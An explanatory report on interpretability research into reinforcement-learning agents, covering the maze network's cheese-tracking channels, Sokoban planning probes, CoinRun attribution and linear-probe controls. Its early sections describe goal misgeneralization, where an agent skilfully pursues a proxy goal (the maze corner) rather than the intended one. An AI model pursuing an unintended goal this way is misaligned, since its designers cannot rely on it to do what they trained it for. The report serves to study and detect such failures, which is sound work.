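# Finding the units of a trained reinforcement-learning agent that track task quantities

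## What it means for part of a network to track a quantity

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Most agents are now neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose coefficients, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. People can therefore build an agent that walks a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese without knowing how it does so. The network may compute the position of the cheese somewhere between taking in the picture and choosing an action, or it may rely on something simpler to compute.

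Interpretability researchers try to find which parts of a network track task quantities, which are variables of the task that a person can define, such as where the goal is, where the agent is, or which way a box will move next. They record the intermediate numbers, or activations, that the network computes for each input, and look for ones that correspond to such a quantity. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason for the search. Watching behaviour can mislead, because an agent that seems to pursue the goal its designers intended may competently pursue a different one in a new setting.

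### From picture to action

A policy network takes an observation and outputs a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. Training aims to raise the expected value of the return, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are future rewards and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The networks discussed here also have a second output, the critic, which gives an estimate v of the return from the current position. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic form of the update, which changes the weights by an amount proportional to (G − v) ∇ log π(a). π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action a that the agent took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of weight change that raises it. The update therefore makes the action more probable if the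 return exceeds the estimate and less probable if it falls short.

This rule does not refer to cheese or boxes, and any internal arrangement that produces good actions on the training levels satisfies it. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained network to find out what it tracks.

Networks that take in images usually begin with convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. The sums from each filter form a two-dimensional grid called a channel, so a layer with 128 filters produces 128 channels. Pooling then shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A residual block applies two convolutions to its input x and adds the result, F(x), to x, so whatever x contained can pass through unaltered.

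The maze agent uses a design called Impala. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes it as three stages, each with one convolution, one pooling step and two residual blocks, for a total of fifteen convolutional layers. The stages shrink a 64×64-pixel image to 32×32, then 16×16, then 8×8. The network then flattens the final grids into one list of numbers and passes it through a fully connected layer to the outputs.

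Filters slide across the picture without rearranging it, so each square in a channel corresponds roughly to a location in the picture. In a 16×16 channel, each square lines up with a patch of 4×4 pixels. The maze occupies a grid of 25×25 squares, so one channel square spans about one and a half maze squares in each direction. Mini and colleagues convert between the two grids by scaling. This works only because the view of the maze stays fixed. In some other games the scenery scrolls as the agent moves, so a given channel square would correspond to a different part of the level at every step.

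A unit's position in a channel matches a square on the board only approximately, though. Every convolution mixes in neighbouring squares, so the value at one square depends on a much wider area than its own patch. Training also doesn't guarantee that a filter's response will line up with the object that caused it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the patterns in many of a Sokoban agent's channels were displaced from the board by a square or two. They had to correct for the shift before they could read the channels.

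### The maze and the corner

The maze network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which modified a game from Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates new levels. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. It receives one 64×64 colour image and chooses among four moves and standing still. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes. Mini and colleagues later examined the trained network, mostly at a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Eleven of those channels appear to track the cheese.

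This network is interesting because of where the cheese was during training. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, placing the cheese at random within the top-right 1×1 square for one network, the top-right 2×2 squares for the next, and so on. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5×5 case. In that network's training mazes, the cheese was never more than four squares from the corner in either direction, or about two and a half squares of a 16×16 channel. Mazes also vary in size, with wall filling the rest of the grid, so the corner of the maze shifts in the image and the cheese shifts with it.

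The position of the cheese and the position of the corner are different quantities, but they nearly coincide on the training mazes. A network that heads for the corner first and then the cheese would collect almost the same reward as one that heads for the cheese from the start. In the 1×1 case, the rewards would be identical. An activation that varies with the cheese's position on the training mazes also varies with the corner's position, so more data from similar mazes will not show which position it tracks.

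A convolutional network can learn to prefer the top-right corner, even though it applies the same filters everywhere. Convolutions pad the border of the image with zeros, and Trumpp and colleagues note that networks can use this padding to learn absolute position. The flattening step also gives each location its own weights.

Langosco and colleagues found such a preference. In one maze experiment, they trained an agent with the cheese always in the corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization. Outside its training conditions, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one in training and no longer does. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent would wander or get stuck. Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a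 proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. These conditions do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a path the agent took. One is a mixture of goal-directed agents, each seeking a different goal; the other is a mixture of "devices", policies that follow fixed rules with no goal. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment while its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-directed mixture than under the device mixture. They could compute this in a small gridworld, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In the maze, "goal" describes the agent's behaviour without specifying what its activations contain.

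In 2019, Evan Hubinger proposed inducing the problem with a fixed goal location, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). That paper rebuilt the task using mazes of a single size, with the top left as the favoured corner.

Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking can be told apart only where they require different moves. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and, in many mazes, later split at a square called the decision square. A maze has at most one decision square, as the forum post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* points out, and it has none if the cheese lies on the way to the corner. Before the decision square, every sensible move leads toward both goals, so the mouse's moves there don't show which one it is pursuing. Mini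 and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those whose cheese lay in the training region, which left 5,239.

### Sokoban and a network with memory

Sokoban is a puzzle played on a grid of walls and floor. The agent must push four boxes onto four target squares by walking into them. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that the game is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The standard boards measure 10×10 with an outer ring of wall, leaving 8×8 squares for play. The agent earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it loses 1 for taking a box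 off a target. Every step also brings a small penalty (0.01 in the original work of Guez and colleagues, 0.1 in that of Taufeeque and colleagues).

Guez and colleagues introduced the network family used here, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. It is recurrent, which means that it carries some of its activations, the hidden state, over from one time step to the next. In a ConvLSTM this memory consists of channels, so it keeps the layout of the board. Each layer holds two sets of them, a cell state c and a hidden state h. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues analyse, the layer uses convolutions to compute four further sets of grids, f, i, j and o, from the encoded observation, the hidden state of the layer below and its own previous hidden state. It then updates its memory square by square:

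c(new) = f · c(old) + i · j

h = o · tanh(c(new))

The value of f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old cell state the layer keeps. The term i, between −1 and 1, is the proposed new content, and j, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it enters the cell state. The last grid, o, scales what the layer passes on. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

The usual model, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers of 32 channels each and runs the stack three times before each action, giving nine layers of sequential computation per move. Each run is called a "tick", and the top layer feeds back into the bottom one at the next tick. A shortcut broadcasts a summary of every channel to the whole board so that distant squares can affect one another quickly, and an extra input grid marks the board's edge. After a billion training steps, the model solved 99% of ordinary test levels.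 It has no built-in simulator of the game, so it must have learned any planning it does from reward alone.

Later researchers work with two separately trained copies. Taufeeque and colleagues use an open one from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). It receives the board as a 10×10 image with one pixel per square. Bush and colleagues trained their own on an 8×8 grid of symbols. In both, each channel has as many squares as the board, so once any displacement is corrected, it doesn't need the rescaling that the maze does.

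Task quantities in Sokoban can concern the future. Bush and colleagues define one that gives, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". Its true value isn't known until the episode is over. Taufeeque and colleagues still found single channels, which they call path channels, that are active on the squares where such pushes will happen. Here too, different quantities are correlated in ordinary play. A competent agent's pushes depend largely on the layout of walls, boxes and targets, so an activation that only responded to a target on the right would correlate with pushes to the right.

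### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that a channel "represents the cheese" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

In the weakest sense, part of a network tracks a quantity if its activation covaries with that quantity over some set of inputs. Researchers can test for this by recording activations on many inputs and comparing them with the quantity. A channel that followed only the corner would easily pass this test on training mazes. In this report, tracking also requires the activation to change when the cheese moves and stay nearly the same when other things change. To test for that, researchers have to vary the cheese's position and the rest of the maze separately.

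The claim may instead be that one can decode the quantity's actual value from the activations. The test is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts the quantity from activations, and score it on inputs it was not fitted to. A channel that is brighter when the cheese is somewhere to the right covaries with the cheese's position but does not give its location. The probe is linear because a flexible enough decoder can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares notions of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, treats linear decodability as one way of spelling out a "usable format". Even a decodable quantity may not affect the network's behaviour, as *Decodability is Not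 Causality* (2026) points out for language models.

A stronger claim is that the agent uses the quantity, meaning that its actions depend on the activation because of the quantity the activation carries. To test this, researchers change the activation during a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), keep the input fixed, and check whether the actions change in the way a change in the quantity would predict. If setting a channel to zero sent the mouse into a wall, that would show that the channel affects the mouse's actions, but not that it does so by carrying the cheese's position. In a study of image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations that altered the answer when replaced even though probes recovered little about the count from them, which leaves it unclear whether those activations affected the answer by carrying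 the count.

A more telling experiment gives the network false information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires three things of a representation: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. An experimenter can record activations with cheese at the bottom left of a maze, then insert them while the mouse is in a maze with cheese at the top. If the mouse heads for the bottom left, cheese position is a much better explanation of the channel's effect than a general role in navigation. Neuroscientists have had to make similar distinctions, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) offers a formal framework for separating the information a neural response carries from its downstream effects.

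The strongest claim is that the quantity influences the choice of action only through this activation. This can be tested by disabling or overwriting the activation and checking whether behaviour still responds when the quantity changes. Someone who wants to be sure of having removed a goal needs this claim to be true, but someone who wants to redirect an agent may not, since partial control can be enough. The claim appears to be false for the maze network. Mini and colleagues could redirect the mouse by editing the eleven channels, but moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably, which suggests that the position of the cheese also reaches the output by routes they had not found.

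## Inspecting activations and attributing decisions to them

Researchers have to pick out a channel before they can test whether it tracks the cheese. The layer that Mini and colleagues studied produces 32,768 unlabelled numbers for every picture. Researchers have narrowed the search by inspecting activations to see what they correspond to, and by calculating how much each activation contributed to an output. Both methods yield candidates quickly but rely heavily on the researcher's judgement.

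### Eleven channels picked by eye

The layer comes after the first residual block in the second of the network's three Impala stages, which is after eight of its fifteen convolutions. Mini and colleagues describe in a forum post on the project how the team found channel 55 by a shortcut. They recorded the layer's activations for a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted one set from the other. Only the cheese had changed, so it accounted for any difference. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, looked through the channels that differed and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. He then set the channel to zero and looked at which moves the network favoured in dozens of mazes. The mouse's preference for the cheese weakened slightly but reliably, and he saw no other effect.

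The team had also built a maze editor linked to a display of the activations, so they could move the cheese around a single maze and watch each 16×16 grid change. When the cheese moved left, the positive patch in channel 55 moved left too. They looked through the channels and saw the same effect in eleven, including channel 55: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113.

Moving the cheese while keeping the maze the same is a better test than looking for channels that are strongly active near the cheese in training mazes, because a channel that followed only the corner would not respond to the move. But this test leaves half of the definition of tracking unchecked, since channel 55 might also change when the walls do. Mini and colleagues examined that separately by substituting activations from other mazes.

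The selection itself is harder to defend. The team did not set a rule for how closely a bright patch must follow the cheese, or in how many mazes, so another person looking through the same 128 grids might have chosen eight channels or fifteen. Visual inspection can also miss information that is spread across channels. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected the first layer of a maze agent from the same family and saw no channel that lit up specifically for the cheese. They then grouped positions with similar values across all 64 channels and, after some sorting by hand, found that the cheese formed its own class, even though the channels looked unremarkable individually.

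Choosing channels by eye may also favor ones that are influential for reasons unrelated to the cheese. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they probably chose channels with unusually large effects on the mouse's moves. As a spot check, they compared channel 55 with channel 52, which they had drawn at random. Channel 52 had less influence, regardless of where the cheese was in the maze that supplied the substitute activations. Differences between the eleven channels and a random eleven could therefore partly reflect how strongly the channels affect the mouse's moves, rather than what information they carry.

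Some channels might pass the same inspection by accident. Convolutions preserve the layout of the picture, and the cheese is its only yellow object. Trim and Grayston found that the pixels fall into four colour groups (dark brown, light brown, yellow and grey). A filter with random weights could respond to yellow, and its channel would then follow the cheese around the maze. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) provides some evidence for this concern. Clusters of neurons were easier to interpret than single neurons even in an untrained image network, although the untrained units mostly reflected low-level properties such as colour. Repeating the cheese inspection on an untrained copy of the maze network would show how many of the eleven channels depend on training to track the cheese.

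In a blind selection, someone with no stake in the result would judge the channels. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) did this for image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They drew 84 units at random from each of nine networks and recruited online workers to judge them. Each worker saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Workers were right about 80% of the time with natural images, compared with 50% for guessing, and much less often when the new images produced less extreme activations. For the maze, raters could look at randomly drawn channels with the maze hidden and mark where they thought the cheese was.

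A program could also select the channels automatically. For each channel, it would find the square with the strongest activation in each of several hundred mazes, convert that square to maze coordinates and measure its distance from the cheese. The researchers would set the distance cutoff beforehand, confirm the chosen channels on new mazes and run the same program on the untrained copy. Taufeeque and colleagues later labelled the channels of their Sokoban agent automatically.

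### Attribution in CoinRun

Inspecting activations this way doesn't show which visible patterns affect the network's outputs. Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues had worked on that problem three years earlier, in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Their agent played CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. The game generates a new layout for every level. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, so the critic's estimate of the return is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted for the time it will take.

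The network was designed to be easy to study. It had five convolutional layers, no memory and no residual connections, so all information had to pass through every layer. After about two billion time steps of training, it failed roughly one level in 200. The recognisable object detectors were concentrated in the third convolutional layer, which had 32 channels.

To reduce those channels to a handful of candidates, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization. They ran a few thousand game frames through the network and arranged the activations in a table M, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. The method then approximates the table as a product:

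M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a direction, a fixed weighting of the 32 channels, and W gives the strength of each direction at each position. None of the entries can be negative, so directions cannot cancel one another. To find out what a direction responds to, the researchers displayed the game patches where it was strongest and labelled it by hand. The labels included "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle", and one ended in a question mark.

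Attribution divides an output, here the critic's estimate, among the activations in a layer that produced it. A simple method multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the estimate changes as that activation changes. This can go badly wrong when an effect levels off. Suppose the estimate rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the method gives the activation no credit, even though it is responsible for the whole rise.

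Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from zero activation to the actual one:

attribution = A(x) · ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Each activation is multiplied by its own average gradient. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the correct amount. In general, the attributions add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), the difference between the estimate for this picture and the estimate when the whole layer is zero. The researchers averaged over ten points on the path. To explain a choice of action instead, one would replace F with the function from the layer's activations to that action's score in the policy output.

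The factorization was more useful when applied to these attributions instead of the raw activations, with positive and negative parts kept separate. It then favoured directions that affected the estimate over directions that were merely active. Most of the resulting directions were close to single channels. An interface coloured each frame of a game by direction, so a viewer could see that a coin raised the estimate and a buzzsaw lowered it.

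The colours can be misleading. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspected that correlated scenery caused this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the end of a level should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be the same, but in the second case the attribution would make walls look harmful.

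The researchers also used the interface to search for time steps at which things had gone much better or worse than the critic's estimate implied. They found a few where a feature had responded to the wrong object, which they called hallucinations. In one, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own grey-blue character crouching against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, but both are informative as natural cases of misrepresentation, in which a feature indicates an object that isn't there and the critic's estimate changes as if it were.

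### Removing a feature from the weights

Up to this point the labels rested on pictures and attributions. To test two of them, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer receive the corresponding direction. If v is the direction, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P. Since v was nearly a single channel, this was almost the same as deleting the next layer's connections to that channel.

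If the labels were right, an agent without the buzzsaw direction should die on buzzsaws much more often and otherwise play as before. The researchers ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
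| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold, and other kinds of failure did not increase. The second edit was nearly as selective, though it also increased collisions with enemies moving right, probably because enemies turn around. General damage to the network would have increased failures of every kind, so this pattern is good evidence that the agent used these directions to avoid those hazards.

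Neither edit shows that the direction was the only route. When the researchers left the network intact and made the buzzsaws invisible, the network failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws, compared with 12.76% after the edit, so the edited network was still detecting many buzzsaws by other means. By repeating the procedure to remove more directions, the researchers reached around 50% blindness by this measure before other abilities suffered. Similarly, the maze network's eleven channels don't account for all of the cheese's influence.

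### Saliency maps and untested stories

The edits also matter because researchers had already been criticised for explaining agents' behaviour from saliency maps with little experimental evidence. A saliency map colours the input image according to how much the network's output depends on each region. Researchers make one by calculating gradients, or by blurring or masking regions and measuring the change in output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from eleven papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

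Atrey and colleagues tested some explanations based on saliency maps by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlighted the area around the tunnel. But the highlighting faded when the bricks were shifted to one side and grew stronger when they were shifted to the other, so it depended on the tunnel's position on the screen as well as on its being a tunnel.

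Their result for Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, is more worrying. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course each time. The map showed that the score region mattered, but not which changes to it would hurt performance. Enemies near the player also looked more salient to a human viewer, but when the researchers measured this over 1,000 frames, they found no substantial relation between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference.

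Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring but cannot support an explanation on their own. They recommended stating what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment could prove the claim wrong.

The CoinRun edits meet that standard for two hazards but give less support to the rest of the study. Hilton and colleagues chose their examples of failures and hallucinations by hand. One could test the coin hallucination by erasing the yellow-brown shape from the background and checking whether the jump in the critic's estimate disappears. The edits also don't validate the attribution numbers. The edited layer feeds both the critic and the policy, so a rise in collisions shows that the agent's actions depended on the direction, but not that the method divided the critic's estimate correctly.

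In later work on the maze agent, Trim and Grayston tested an explanation suggested by a saliency map. In one maze, the map was bright near the cheese, but the mouse moved away from the cheese, towards the top-right corner. They proposed that the corner might be a subgoal, a place the agent visits on its way to the cheese. If so, a mouse that starts in the corner should head for the cheese. In their test maze, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%. This was enough to reject the simple version of the subgoal explanation, although the evidence comes from only one maze. Saliency methods are still in use. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied two of them to compare five kinds of agent on CoinRun.

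### Whether interpretable features need varied levels

All of these methods assume that the network has features a person can recognise. Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis is that such features, for example object detectors, tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training is varied enough at that level. An agent trained on a few game levels can memorise them, so it gains little from learning a general coin detector. With enough variety, memorising stops working and general features become useful. They did not claim that variety is always sufficient, since a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

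Their first piece of evidence was which layer had readable features. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but uses a small set of images and a few fixed rules. The layer that located objects was readable. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorised combinations of colours, and later ones held mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

They also trained networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers independently rated the eight features that the interface extracted from each network, according to whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. Averaged over both networks and both raters, the results were:

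| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is large, but the ratings are unreliable. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters weren't told the number of levels, but they could partly guess it, because a network that has memorised its levels produces an unusually smooth estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. Even with perfect ratings, the experiment could not separate the effect of diversity from that of generalization, since both rose together.

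*Understanding RL Vision* also reports a result that fits less neatly with its hypothesis that diverse training data leads to interpretable features. It tests a method that starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to produce a picture that strongly activates a chosen channel. This works well on classifiers of photographs, but on the CoinRun network it gave featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Retraining on a version of the game with randomly generated object images made no noticeable difference. The paper suggests that the relevant kind of diversity may depend on what the task demands, and an agent can solve CoinRun with simple visual shortcuts however varied the images are. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

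No direct test appears to have followed. The closest support comes from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, in which Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data. The networks stored individual examples when they had few to train on, and general features of the data when they had many. In an extension published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that the switch came once each feature had appeared about ten times. These results support the proposed mechanism, but only in networks that have no levels and take no actions.

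Other results show no benefit from more data. Zimmermann and colleagues compared classifiers trained on one million and 400 million images and found no practically relevant gain in how well people could predict single units. This counts only weakly against the hypothesis, because one million photographs may already be diverse enough. The forum post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is closer to the original setting. It describes a five-layer network, modelled on the CoinRun one, that learned the key-collecting game Heist from an unlimited supply of generated levels. No channel specialised in a particular object. This counts against the hypothesis if "interpretable" means one channel per object, but less so if a readable pattern can be spread over many channels, as the post reports.

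*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) later showed that the way training data is generated can substantially affect how easily interpretability tools reveal a language model's quirk, even among models trained to have the same quirk to the same strength. The study did not vary diversity in Hilton's sense.

The fifteen maze networks of Langosco and colleagues would allow a cleaner test because they differ in how widely the cheese was scattered during training. If the hypothesis holds for this one task quantity, the number of cheese-tracking channels, counted automatically, should rise with the size of the region where the cheese could appear.

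## Decoding quantities with linear probes

Linear probes start from a chosen quantity, whereas inspection depends on a person recognising a pattern. A researcher chooses a quantity, such as the direction of the next push, labels thousands of inputs with its true value, and trains the probe to predict that value from the network's activations. The network's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the quantity can take several values, or classes. A linear probe computes a score for each class k:

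lₖ = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights, one per activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

If g holds two activations, 2 and −1, and the weights are (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "left", then the scores are 2 and −1, and the probability of "right" is e²/(e² + e⁻¹), or about 95%. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct class more probable. For a numerical quantity, such as a distance, the researcher fits a linear regression instead.

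Each wₖ is also a direction in activation space, so researchers can add it to the activations to test whether the agent uses the information the probe decodes.

### What a high score has to beat

A probe's high score alone is weak evidence that the network learned to compute the quantity. The quantity may already be easy to read from the input, or the probe may have learned to compute it. Researchers use several controls to check for these possibilities.

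One control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If it does as well as the probe on the network's activations, the network's processing added nothing the probe needed. This test is lenient, though, because a linear probe on pixels or symbols can only compute a weighted sum of the inputs, and a network that combines them at random might beat it.

A stricter comparison gives the probe activations from an untrained copy of the network, which has the same architecture but random weights. This copy still mixes information from neighbouring squares and, if it is recurrent, holds traces of recent inputs, so only a score above the copy's is evidence of learning. Sometimes the two scores barely differ. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found that a probe for parts of speech was about as accurate on one layer of ELMo, an early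 language model, as on a random representation.

Random labels test the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always have label 12, and trained the probe to predict those labels. They called this a control task. A network has no reason to represent arbitrary labels, so success should come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. They then defined

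selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, the difference between the two scores. Linear probes were more selective than MLP probes (which add nonlinear layers) at similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep probes small.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are quite unlike real language, because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so comparing selectivity between two networks can mislead.

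For an agent, it also matters how one shuffles the labels, because consecutive time steps resemble each other and some positions favour some answers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) handles this in sequence models by shuffling the labels of whole sequences. Its control probes stayed at the accuracy available from position alone, between about 18% and 50% depending on the task, while the real probes reached 94% to 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a probe gains nothing by inferring the position. In Sokoban, one could shuffle push directions between episodes, among squares with the same location and contents. A probe that beat this control would have to use more than where boxes usually go.

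One can also score a probe on both accuracy and complexity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a version based on minimum description length, in which a quantity counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. But a low score from a simple probe may mean only that the network stores the quantity in a form the probe can't extract.

### Visible, remembered and predicted quantities

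A successful probe is less informative when the network could have copied the quantity from its input. The cheese is visible in every picture of the maze, and even an untrained network could pass along the cheese's position, so decoding it from the maze network would be unsurprising.

The result is more informative if the agent has to remember the quantity. If an agent saw food 200 steps ago and has since walked away, a probe on its current observation can only guess the food's location from whatever features of the observation correlate with it. If a probe on the activations does better, the activations must have carried the information forward. An untrained recurrent network is the natural control, because it also retains some of its recent inputs.

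Predicted quantities raise a different problem, because a probe might compute the prediction itself. A Sokoban board is fully visible, and after training Bush and colleagues' agent always takes its highest-scoring action, so in principle someone could work out its next pushes from the boards it has seen. A linear probe on the raw board can't do that calculation, but a large enough nonlinear probe might learn to solve Sokoban. Success with a very small probe suggests that the network has already done most of the calculation.

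### Steps and pushes in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues probed for two quantities at each square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which a box will next be pushed off the square, and "agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both can be up, down, left, right or never, and the labels change as the agent moves.

The researchers ran the trained agent, which solves 97.3% of unseen levels, for 3,000 episodes to collect training data and for 1,000 episodes on separate levels to test the probes. The training set has 106,600 time steps and the test set has 25,700, each with 64 squares. A 1×1 probe receives only the 32 cell-state activations at the square it classifies. With five classes, it has 160 weights, far too few to memorise millions of examples. A 3×3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights.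 The researchers trained separate probes for each of the three layers, with five random starts for each probe.

Accuracy would be a poor measure, because the agent never touches most squares again. The researchers used macro F1. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

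Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90% of squares are "never" and a probe always predicts "never". Its accuracy is 90%, and for the "never" class its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. The other four classes each have an F1 of 0, so macro F1 is 0.95/5, or about 0.19.

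Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues give for each class produces these values of macro F1:

| Probe's input | Agent approach, 1×1 | Agent approach, 3×3 | Box push, 1×1 | Box push, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The 1×1 baseline is very easy to beat. A square has only seven possible contents, such as wall, box or empty target, so the baseline probe can produce at most seven different outputs, and it never predicted "up", "down" or "left". The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison because it can use nearby walls and boxes. It scores about twice as high as the 1×1 baseline, but still far below the probes on the cell state.

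Bush and colleagues also argue that the agent stores these quantities at the matching squares of its memory, because widening the probe helps much less on the cell state than on the observation. They found the same with 5×5 and 7×7 probes. The argument is convincing for box pushes in layer 2, where the wider probe adds about one point. For agent steps in layer 1 it adds eight points, so some of that information may sit in neighbouring squares. The probes also combine all 32 channels, so they don't show whether a single channel would do as well. Taufeeque and colleagues later made that comparison.

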